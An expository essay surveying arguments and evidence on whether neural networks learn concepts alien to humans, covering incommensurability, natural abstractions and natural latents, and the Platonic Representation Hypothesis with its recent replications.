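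Freiesleben and König (2023) defend the third step in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* The paper lists misconceptions in research on explaining AI, including the belief that networks "accidentally" learn human concepts. People who believe this assume that a complex task can only be solved with the concepts humans use for it. Freiesleben and König answer that humans share concepts partly because they have to communicate about the world, and that networks have not been trained under this requirement. People also face many different tasks, whereas a network trained for a single classification can often take a shortcut. Freiesleben's later chapter mentions a network that may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

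The two authors add that dropout, a common training technique that switches off neurons at random, forces a network to spread information over many neurons. But a network can spread a familiar concept over many neurons too.

The third step also depends on where human concepts come from. Freiesleben points out that if networks developed the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people form theirs to solve prediction tasks. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought instead that humans have an inborn sense of which things are alike. Freiesleben also allows that human concepts may just be social conventions, in which case we would have no reason to expect a network that learned without people to develop them.

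Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong, provide some evidence for the second step. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In another case that Freiesleben cites, buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan. Freiesleben also reports a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that classifiers often rely on patterns that people don't use but that do predict the right label, on new pictures as well as old ones. If they are right, a model can make such mistakes without having learned nonsense. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful predictive concepts that humans don't use than ones that they do.

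Even if Freiesleben is right, we can't infer from this which of the available concepts a given network will learn. He thinks networks probably learn both kinds. For instance, researchers using concept vectors have found that image classifiers use the colour red to recognise fire engines, as a child might.

### Incommensurable abstractions

Fazi (2021) goes further in *Beyond Human*, arguing that a person not only would not but could not have formed the representations that a program learns when it is trained to recognise a handwritten zero from thousands of scans. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval, whereas the program detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels, which it stores as tables of numbers.

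Fazi calls human and machine abstraction "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common standard of comparison. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had used the word in 1962 for successive scientific theories. Fazi applies it to machines because, she argues, two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and people and computers have none. Attempts to explain a network might then fail because there was never a human representation to translate it into.

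The example of the zero does not support so strong a conclusion. An unfamiliar process can produce a familiar grouping, as when a classifier might recognise sweaters from thousands of pixels at once. And the person who sees an oval can't say how her own visual system produced it from the light on her retina. If a concept were foreign to us whenever we couldn't follow the processing behind it, many of our own concepts would be foreign too.

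The appeal to common experience is harder to assess. People blind from birth can learn a good deal about colours from sighted people, so people can communicate about something that only one of them has experienced. Fazi could answer that the blind and the sighted still share the rest of human life. Her view is also milder than the word "incommensurable" suggests. She accepts that people can compare their thinking with a machine's, though only ever partially. She also notes Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. People can come to understand a term that has no equivalent in the language of their own theory, so on this reading they might also be able to learn an incommensurable machine concept.

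### Too many dimensions

The scale of machine learning is another reason to expect that people will have trouble understanding its concepts. The information scholar Jenna Burrell (2016), whose work Fazi discusses, distinguished three ways in which an algorithm can be opaque. A company or government may keep it secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, which fits badly with human-scale reasoning and the ways people look for meaning. Publishing the algorithm and teaching people to read code would address the first two problems but not the third.

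Fazi connects this with a distinction that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001. Traditional statisticians choose a fairly simple model that they hope resembles the process behind their data, while machine learning researchers accept any model that predicts well. A simple model leaves things out, and a person can usually understand what remains. A model chosen only for its predictions doesn't have to be simple, so Fazi concludes that abstraction in machine learning is no longer a means of simplifying.

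Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws the most sweeping conclusion. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts we use and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He expects that GPT-3's internal workings would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers. Burrell's mismatch would make a network hard to read whatever it had learned, but Yudkowsky also claims that the thoughts a reader would find there are foreign to us. He considers this very likely but cites no experiment.

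### People also keep what works

People also routinely learn from results without knowing why something works. Brewers saved the froth of one batch to start the next long before anyone knew it contained living yeast. Bakers learn by feel when to stop kneading. Insurers set prices from tables of how many people die at each age, and the tables work without listing the causes of death. Basketball teams record how many points they gain or lose while each player is on court, and may keep a player with a good record even if no coach can say what he does right.

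As a reconstruction, the reply has three steps.

1. People acquire some rules and groupings by keeping what has worked, and cannot say why they work.
2. These rules and groupings are human all the same, because people have them, act on them and teach them to others.
3. So learning from results does not by itself make a concept foreign to human thought.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith would judge whether an AI system is alien by comparing its overall behaviour with that of humans. He writes that an AI isn't shown to be alien just because its behaviour comes from a complicated tangle of heuristics, since human behaviour does too. Showing that its heuristics work differently from ours isn't enough either. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems' motivations, but the point applies equally well to their concepts.

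One might object that the brewers already had the concepts of froth, batch and beer, so they could say what they were adding even though they couldn't explain why it worked. A network may lack the explanation and also use groupings that nobody can describe.

### A move that scored 54%

A chess player preparing an opening consults a database of past games. In a certain position, one move has scored 54% and another 51%, each in 1,000 games. (A win counts as one point and a draw as half.) She chooses the first move.

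She can name both moves, and she knows what each does to the position and how often each has succeeded. But she can't explain why the first move has done better. She may suspect that it gives her bishop more room, but the percentages would be the same if the real reason were something else.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. If there were no draws, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

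√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1000 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 1000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The observed difference of 3 points is only about 1.3 times as large. If the moves were in fact equally good, a gap of at least 3 points in one direction or the other would turn up about 18% of the time. Draws make the scores less variable, and if four games in ten were drawn the figure would be about 8%. Without draws, it would take roughly 2,100 games with each move before the same gap passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

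The player probably also knows that respectable opening moves tend to be about equally good. Suppose that the true difference between two such moves is typically about 1 point. Formally, it follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Combining this with the database, and again ignoring draws, shrinks the estimated advantage from 3 points to

3 × 1² / (1² + 2.2²) ≈ 0.5 points,

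and the probability that the first move is really better comes to about 70%. Even this assumes a fair comparison. If stronger players happen to prefer the first move, it will score well for reasons that have nothing to do with the move.

Still, she has to play something, and a 70% chance is a good enough reason to choose one move over another. Training a network involves many similar choices. Each adjustment usually relies on a small batch of examples and may well be a mistake, but the errors tend to average out over very many adjustments.

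The player has not formed a new concept, because she only looked up one position and learned nothing about positions missing from the database. A network has to respond to new positions, so it needs some way of grouping them. Its human counterpart would be a player who, after years of study, feels that certain positions call for a certain move. She is right more often than chance, even in positions she has never seen, but she can't say what the positions have in common. She has a grouping that she applies to new cases and acts on. Trained intuition therefore supports the reply better than win rates do, since it shows that people can have concepts, and not only preferences, that they can't explain.

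### Three variables and thousands of terms

Someone might accept all this and still feel that a network with millions of weights is a different sort of thing. Consider an insurer that predicts what a driver will cost it in a year, in pounds, with a regression, a formula fitted to past cases:

cost = 900 − 10 × years of driving + 200 × recent accidents + 20 × thousands of kilometres a year.

For a driver with ten years' experience, one recent accident and 15,000 kilometres a year, the prediction is 900 − 100 + 200 + 300 = £1,300. Each additional accident adds £200 for any driver. People can read the formula without knowing why accidents predict further accidents.

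Now the insurer adds an interaction, a term that depends on two variables at once: −5 × years of driving × recent accidents. One more accident then adds £150 for a driver with ten years' experience but £100 for a driver with twenty. An accident no longer adds the same amount for every driver, but the formula is still easy enough to explain.

With 100 variables and a term for each variable, each pair and each set of three, the formula has 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750 terms. Accidents appear in 4,951 of them, so the effect of one more accident depends on the other 99 facts about the driver. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each term would need about 463 hours to work out one prediction.

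The formula still contains nothing new in kind. Each term is a number multiplied by one, two or three facts, and the clerk could follow every step. But as Fazi says of networks, being able to carry out a calculation hardly counts as understanding it. The clerk would want a summary. Perhaps nearly all of the 4,951 terms together amount to something like "accidents matter less for experienced drivers and more for those who drive at night", which a person could learn in a minute and lose little accuracy. It may also be that no short summary predicts nearly as well as the full formula, in which case the difference in size would have the same practical effect as a difference in kind. We can't determine which is true by counting terms, because it depends on the particular formula.

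A better candidate for a difference in kind is that a network builds its own intermediate variables, while the insurer chose "accidents" and "years of driving" because people already had words for them. But some cases fall between these two. For example, the product of years and accidents is a quantity nobody had named, and the fitting procedure set its weight.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that concepts learned from results are inherently alien, since a single brewer or baker is a counterexample. It does not show that any actual network's concepts are similar to ours. People who keep what works can keep only what they can notice and remember, and they notice it with human senses during human activities. A network has different limits, and it could still succeed with many different groupings, so whether it learns familiar ones depends on what else guides its learning.

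### What "data-driven" leaves out

Calling a system data-driven conflates four things that can vary separately: the objective, or what training rewards; the data, or the examples the system learns from; the scale of the model and of its training; and the inductive bias, or whatever makes the system prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

Every learner has an inductive bias, so strictly speaking nothing learns purely from data. Suppose the examples are that an input of 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. The rule *y* = *x* fits them, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). For an input of 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. The three examples alone cannot settle which rule is right, just as a thousand green emeralds could not settle whether all emeralds are green or grue.

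A network's bias comes partly from its architecture, which is how its neurons are connected, and partly from its starting weights. Freiesleben gives the example of convolutional networks, in which only neighbouring nodes are connected. Engineers designed them for images, where nearby points often belong to the same object, so such a network has some human knowledge about images built in before it processes any. That knowledge could push the network towards human groupings even though training rewards only results, a possibility the argument for foreign concepts leaves out. Biases might also push different learners towards the same groupings without anyone intending it, as theories of convergence propose.

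### Objective and scale

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these factors matter for image models. They used 1.46 million responses that other researchers had collected from 5,301 people, who looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. A network's choice was the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations.

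How often a network agreed with people depended substantially on its training objective but little on its architecture. Training a network on larger and more varied collections of pictures, or on pictures with text, increased agreement, but making the network larger did not consistently do so.

The study also bears on the idea that success alone determines what a network learns. Across all the models, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of picture classification, had almost no correlation with agreement with people (0.099, where 1 would be perfect). More accurate networks were not reliably closer to human judgements or further from them.

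Later evidence on how much the learning objective matters is mixed. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained to sort pictures into just eight broad classes matched human similarity judgements better than every ready-made model in the comparison, including models trained on far more detailed information. Human categories may still have played a part, because the eight classes came from CLIP, a model that had learned to match pictures with text. By contrast, *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) cites a large study in which networks with quite different objectives resembled people to a comparable degree. It adds that this resemblance might exist only at a coarse level, such as telling animals from vehicles. Two networks could then score the same overall even if only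 one of them sorted dogs as people do.

Changes in the training objectives of language models also weaken the argument for foreign concepts. Freiesleben and König could say in 2023 that effective communication had not been a constraint in training. But many developers now go on to train their models to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which puts at least some pressure on the models to communicate. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained to follow instructions had a particular advantage in matching how people organise concepts.

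*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) collects conflicting results on whether larger language models are better at predicting activity in human brains. One study found that each tenfold increase in model size improved predictions by the same amount. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, to account for the fact that a larger model supplies more numbers from which to predict the brain data. With that adjustment, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Burrell's mismatch may well make large models harder to interpret, but these results give little reason to think that models' groupings become steadily less like ours as the models grow.

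### Human text and self-play

The data make the most obvious difference, because they are the main route by which human categories can get into a model.

| Learner | What training rewards | What it learns from | How human categories get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | winning at Go | games against itself | the rules of Go and the program's design |
| Image classifier | predicting the label | pictures that people took and labelled | the labels and the choice of pictures |
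| Language model in its first stage of training | predicting the next word | text, mostly written by people | the words and whatever people chose to write about |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games, and surpassed the best human players within three days. AlphaZero later learned chess the same way. Fazi describes AlphaGo Zero's autonomy as doubled, since both its outputs and its training inputs were somewhat independent of human knowledge. She objects to calling it "superhuman", which suggests more of what people have, and prefers "non-human".

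This is the best case for the view that nothing pushes a network towards human categories. But people invented the game, and some features of a position affect any player's chances of winning. A person or program that never recognized when stones were about to be captured would lose.

A language model is in nearly the opposite situation. Carlsmith argues that such models plausibly acquire many human-like representations because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing, and that they need to grasp what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness" early on. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have aimed human motives directly at spreading one's genes, because until recently no human had that concept. He also notes that researchers who look inside current models often find recognisable representations, but he warns of serious selection effects, since researchers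 are more likely to find and report the representations they can make sense of.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that training on human text makes a model human-like. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this does not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They argue that a system that predicts many different people likewise need not resemble any of them internally.

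However, the actress example suggests that learning from data can produce human concepts. The actress is sober, but she certainly has the concept of being drunk, and she must distinguish a maudlin drunk from a quarrelsome one to predict them correctly. Training a model to predict human text similarly favors learning the distinctions that people draw in it. Yudkowsky makes a better argument for foreign concepts in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that words expose only part of the surface of human thought, so nobody can put the rest into a dataset. A model might therefore learn which things people call honest but identify them in a way no person does.

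A model may also learn distinctions that people do not draw. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes a model in training that has to continue a medical report. The patient is confused and shaking, and the report is about to give their blood ammonia level. The model assigns a probability of 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The next word is "normal", so training slightly weakens whatever favoured "elevated". The doctor only had to record a measurement, but the model has to guess it from the rest of the case. If some combination of symptoms that no doctor has singled out would improve the guess, training will favour it, because gradient descent, as Yudkowsky and Soares write, "reinforces whatever works, regardless of its provenance".

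Training on human text encourages a model to learn human concepts, but doesn't limit it to them. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that we would find quite strange motives in current systems if we really understood them.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, differs from a language model in its objective, architecture and scale as well as its data, so any difference between their concepts could come from any of these. To find out which, researchers would have to change one factor at a time. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* notes that systematic work of this kind on language models was still limited in 2025.

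## Why different learners might arrive at the same concepts

Learners with different objectives, data and designs still learn about the same world. If some ways of grouping things in that world are much more useful than others, very different learners might settle on the same groupings, and machine concepts would often match human ones even if nobody planned it. Some researchers have tried to prove that idealised learners converge in this way, and others have looked for signs of convergence inside real networks.

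### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An astronomer who wants to predict a planet's orbit can treat its star as a single point with a certain mass. The star contains an enormous number of particles, but almost none of the detail about them affects a planet so far away. The same summary works for the other planets and for a passing comet. A summary like this, which drops most of the detail about a thing but keeps what matters for predicting the rest of the world, is called an abstraction.

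John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a fairly short summary of most things captures all their effects on distant parts of the world, that people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of other learners, including neural networks, will come to use the same ones. On this view, even a visitor from another planet could arrive at the concept "tree", because things with trunks also tend to have roots and branches, and noticing this would help the visitor find a way through a forest.

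The hypothesis allows that some people have concepts others don't yet have. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but after a week somewhere snowy they would recognise it as a kind of thing. A machine trained on data unfamiliar to people could likewise have concepts that nobody has yet. Wentworth expects people to be able to use most of these, at least until computers become powerful enough that some concepts could be too large for a human brain.

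One objection to this hypothesis is that even human cultures differ in their concepts. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would find hard to follow, and a neural network presumably differs from both much more than they differ from each other. A defender can answer that there are a limited number of good ways to summarize the world, and that each culture uses the ones that suit its tools and needs. This seems plausible, but it weakens the hypothesis, because a machine's concepts could then come from the same set as ours and still be different ones.

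### Natural latents

The best-developed mathematical result in this area concerns latent variables, which a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, a doctor may explain a fever and a cough by an infection. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob could work out her variable from his.

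The answer depends on two conditions. Alice's variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. For someone who knows Λ, seeing *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Statisticians also say that Λ screens off the parts from each other. Λ satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to recover it, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

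Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. A small chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the exact positions and speeds of the particles in one chunk by studying those in a distant chunk.

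The main theorem is that a natural latent is a function of any other variable that screens off the parts. Suppose Bob's variable *M* screens off *X*₁ from *X*₂ but leaves him unsure about Λ. If he looks at *X*₁, he can work out Λ. But Λ is also a function of *X*₂, so he has learned something about *X*₂ from *X*₁. This contradicts the assumption that *M* screens them off, so *M* must determine Λ.

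The same argument is very short in the language of information theory. Entropy, *H*, measures how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information, *I*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

*H*(Λ | *M*) = *I*(*f*₁(*X*₁); *f*₂(*X*₂) | *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *M*) = 0.

The first step holds because *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both equal Λ, and knowing a quantity leaves no uncertainty about it. The second holds because processing data cannot add information, and the last follows from mediation. Bob has no uncertainty left about Λ once he knows *M*.

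It follows that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's. Their variables carry the same information in different forms, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his variable, since someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁ again. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

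### A biased coin

Suppose we toss a coin 2,000 times and split the tosses into two halves. The coin lands heads 70% of the time, but we don't know this. If the first half contains 700 heads, we will expect about 700 in the second. Someone who already knew the bias would expect 700 whatever happened in the first half, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. The proportion of heads in either half typically differs from the true bias by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, and the two halves will rarely differ by more than about 5 points. We can therefore estimate the bias fairly precisely from either half, and the bias is approximately a natural latent.

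Alice might describe the coin by its chance of heads, 0.7, and Bob by its odds, 7 to 3. Each can easily work out the other's number. A third learner, Dana, might use a complete physical description of the coin and how we toss it. Her description also screens off the two halves, so in principle she can calculate the 0.7 from it. But Alice cannot work out Dana's description from the 0.7, because it includes details such as the coin's colour. The guarantee is only that the natural latent can be calculated from other learners' variables, not the reverse.

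Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the theorem holds when redundancy is imperfect. Their example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and they ask which side came up more often in the first 1,000 tosses. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 tosses can usually tell, with an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, where a fair toss has 1 bit. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, because 1,000 tosses locate the bias to within about 0.03. Much doubt remains only if the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the range.

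The bound in the approximate theorem is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias should therefore have at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side won. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. But knowing the winner does not reveal the bias. If we know only that heads won the first half, learning that it won by 900 to 100 will still change our expectations for the second half. The winner is therefore approximately redundant but does not screen off the halves from each other, so it is not a natural latent.

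### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the learners divide the world into the same two parts and already make the same predictions about them. Someone who projected "grue" would expect emeralds first dug up in 2041 to be blue, so the theorem does not apply to a comparison of her concepts with ours. The theorem also assumes that each learner's variable explains the whole connection between the parts.

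A natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that quantity. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition. They are correlated, but no informative quantity can be determined with certainty both from the father's height alone and from the son's alone. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate.

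Real networks raise further difficulties. Two networks rarely make exactly the same predictions, and the activations in a middle layer need not screen off anything in particular. Even if they do, a concept can be a function of the activations without being easy to compute from them. The product of two large primes determines both primes, yet finding them may take impractically long. Similarly, a network's activations could determine a human concept that no simple probe would find. The theorem also doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

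Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect networks to use natural latents. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest summary that is sufficient for its task, and a system with unreliable inputs will tend to rely on information that many of them share. Natural latents fit both descriptions. But Wentworth and Lorell have not proved that learners behave this way, and the claim needs evidence from actual networks.

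### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of that evidence comes from comparing networks with one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this comparison, pictures and texts are different shadows of the same world.

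An image model and a language model put their activations in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so we cannot compare the coordinates directly. Huh and colleagues compare which items each model places close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model. Each model turned each item into a point, called an embedding. For each item *i*, they listed the *k* nearest pictures according to one model, *N*ₐ(*i*), and the *k* nearest captions according to the other, *N*ᵦ(*i*), and calculated the share of items that appeared on both lists:

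*s*ᵢ = |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*.

For example, if *k* is 2 and a robin's nearest pictures show an owl and a gull, while its nearest captions describe the owl and a garden, the robin scores 1/2. The overall score is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10, and unrelated models would then score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models, even though they had learned from text alone. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks also resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. But the best agreement between pictures and text was only 0.16, which means that of the ten items each model placed closest to a given item, fewer than two were the same on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

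"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. First, the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell huskies from wolves can rely on snow, but one that also has to describe the weather cannot treat snow as a sign of wolves. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, which may stop large models from each adopting a different complicated one. The first cause is a good reply to the claim that many groupings reduce the error equally well, since this becomes less likely as tasks are added. The other two are less certain, because there may be no single best representation and learners may differ in what is simple for them.

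Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is exact. Some models learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. The best possible learner of this type gives observations *a* and *b* a similarity equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

If sea and sand each appear in 20% of observations and appear together in 10%, the fraction is 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 2.5. Sea and sand occur together 2.5 times as often as they would by chance, so the learner places them close together. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, the fractions are the same for pictures and sentences, and both learners learn the same similarities.

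Pictures and sentences leave out different things. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse. They also found that more detailed captions increased agreement between the models. They don't expect a system built for one narrow task to converge, because it may do better with a shortcut.

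### Translating between embeddings

If two models arrange things in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's embeddings into the other's. An early example, from 2013, used word embeddings for different human languages. The relations between words were so similar across languages that a linear map, which can only do things like rotate and stretch the space, was enough to translate between them. Huh and colleagues also cite work in which a single linear map connected an image model to a language model well enough for the pair to caption pictures.

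These methods usually learn the map from matched pairs, such as a picture and its caption. Jha and others (2025) translate embeddings without any pairs by using *cycle consistency*, which requires that an embedding translated into the other space and back again end up where it started. A translator that turned every cat into a dog on the way out and every dog into a cat on the way back would also meet this requirement, so the two spaces need enough distinctive structure in common to rule out such swaps. Successful translation without pairs is therefore better evidence of shared structure than translation with them. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), who mention this work in *Back into Plato's Cave*, caution that results of this type across pictures and text come from restricted settings, such as datasets with a hundred categories, and do not scale to realistic data.

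Even a perfect translation between two models would not tell a person what either embedding means.

### How much do the models really share?

Several groups have since repeated the measurements. Unrelated models can appear similar, partly because some similarity measures rise by chance as the number of dimensions grows, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which will be higher than a typical score even if all the matches are due to chance.

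To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only agreement above a level that shuffled data rarely reached. After the correction, the nearest-neighbour score's correlation with language ability stayed near 0.85. For a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are.

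Koepke and colleagues question how close those neighbours are. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, and both models will find it. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the nearest-neighbour score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections.

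The score did not fall when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models did share a broad division into categories. In another test, Koepke and colleagues averaged the pictures in each category into one point and compared the distances between categories. These distances had a correlation of 0.79 between image and language models, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. On the distances between individual pictures, image and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as image models agreed with each other. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

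Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer agreed more with image models as they improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that the captions are partly responsible. The correlation between a language model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean and informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement with the image model did not correlate significantly with performance on a mathematics test.

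In the same study, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3 with good captions, higher than CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Pairs of models that shared a type of input scored about 0.5. However, Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results show that the trend holds at the coarse level but do not address the objection about fine detail.

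Scale may not close the remaining gap. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the gap comes from the data. Two photographs of city streets had a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44 because one mentioned red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, although the image model represented their photographs very differently.

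Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In a language model, subtracting "king" from "queen" and adding "man" usually gives a point close to "woman". A linear map that takes every concept to its counterpart would have to preserve such relations. On a set of 15,455 analogies, the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every language model but less than 45% for every image model. Some of this gap reflects the limits of what pictures can show, because many of the analogies involve countries and capitals, which are hard to recognise from a handful of photographs. This fits the paper's argument that a larger model cannot recover information that its data lack.

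The dispute continues. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the directions from one sample to another agree across independently trained models, even where the samples' positions differ. This is hard to reconcile with the failed analogies, which also depend on directions. So far, the best-supported finding is that image and language models share broad categories, while the finer arrangement depends a good deal on the type of data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for convergence also fits the weaker claim that large datasets may lead models to similar useful structures without bringing them closer to reality.

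### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Models with different architectures can learn the same concepts even when no person has those concepts. In their research on adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns that predict the right label but that people do not use. These patterns also worked for networks with other architectures.

Besides learning about the same world, models have similar architectures and are trained on similar data from the internet. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that many developers deliberately aim for human-like performance. Two language models may agree because both learned from text that people wrote. That would make their concepts more human, but it would not show that every learner in the same world must arrive at those concepts.

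Some evidence connects models with people directly. Huh and colleagues compared how often colours occur together in photographs with how language models arrange colour words. Both gave roughly the layout that people perceive, with similar colours near each other. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) likewise reports that the features image and language models share reflect distinctions that match human judgements. These results are encouraging for familiar concepts like "red", but they provide little evidence about concepts for which people have no judgements to compare.

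### Three reasons to expect divergence

In the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, DelRivo gives three reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, might have different concepts from ours.

There may be many good ways to divide the world into concepts, and ours may reflect human needs and brains. More useful concepts than ours may also exist, and a system that needs accurate answers to hard scientific questions would have a reason to invent them. The truth about the world may also be very strange, in which case a system would move away from our concepts as its understanding improved.

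DelRivo notes that the last reason conflicts with the first. If reality leaves the choice of concepts open, learners may end up with different ones for no deep reason. If reality strongly constrains the choice, they will converge, though possibly on concepts that people have not reached. Two advanced systems might then understand each other far better than we understood either.

He also recognises that new concepts take computing power to develop and perhaps more to use, and that simpler concepts are sometimes enough. You can predict where a cannonball will land without quantum mechanics, for example. But an advanced concept can make a hard problem easy, as often happens in mathematics. He expects the extra computing power to matter less as systems become more capable.

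His predictions differ by type of concept. For perceptual concepts such as "dog", "table" and "round", he thinks a system that has learned to pick out the right things is unlikely to diverge from us as it improves, because there may be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. He expects theoretical concepts to diverge considerably. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts in fundamental physics but not their concept of a dog, and he expects AI to continue the process. He also expects new specialised concepts that exist only because of some activity. Nobody would have thought of a pawn without chess, and a system that takes up new activities will need new concepts for them.

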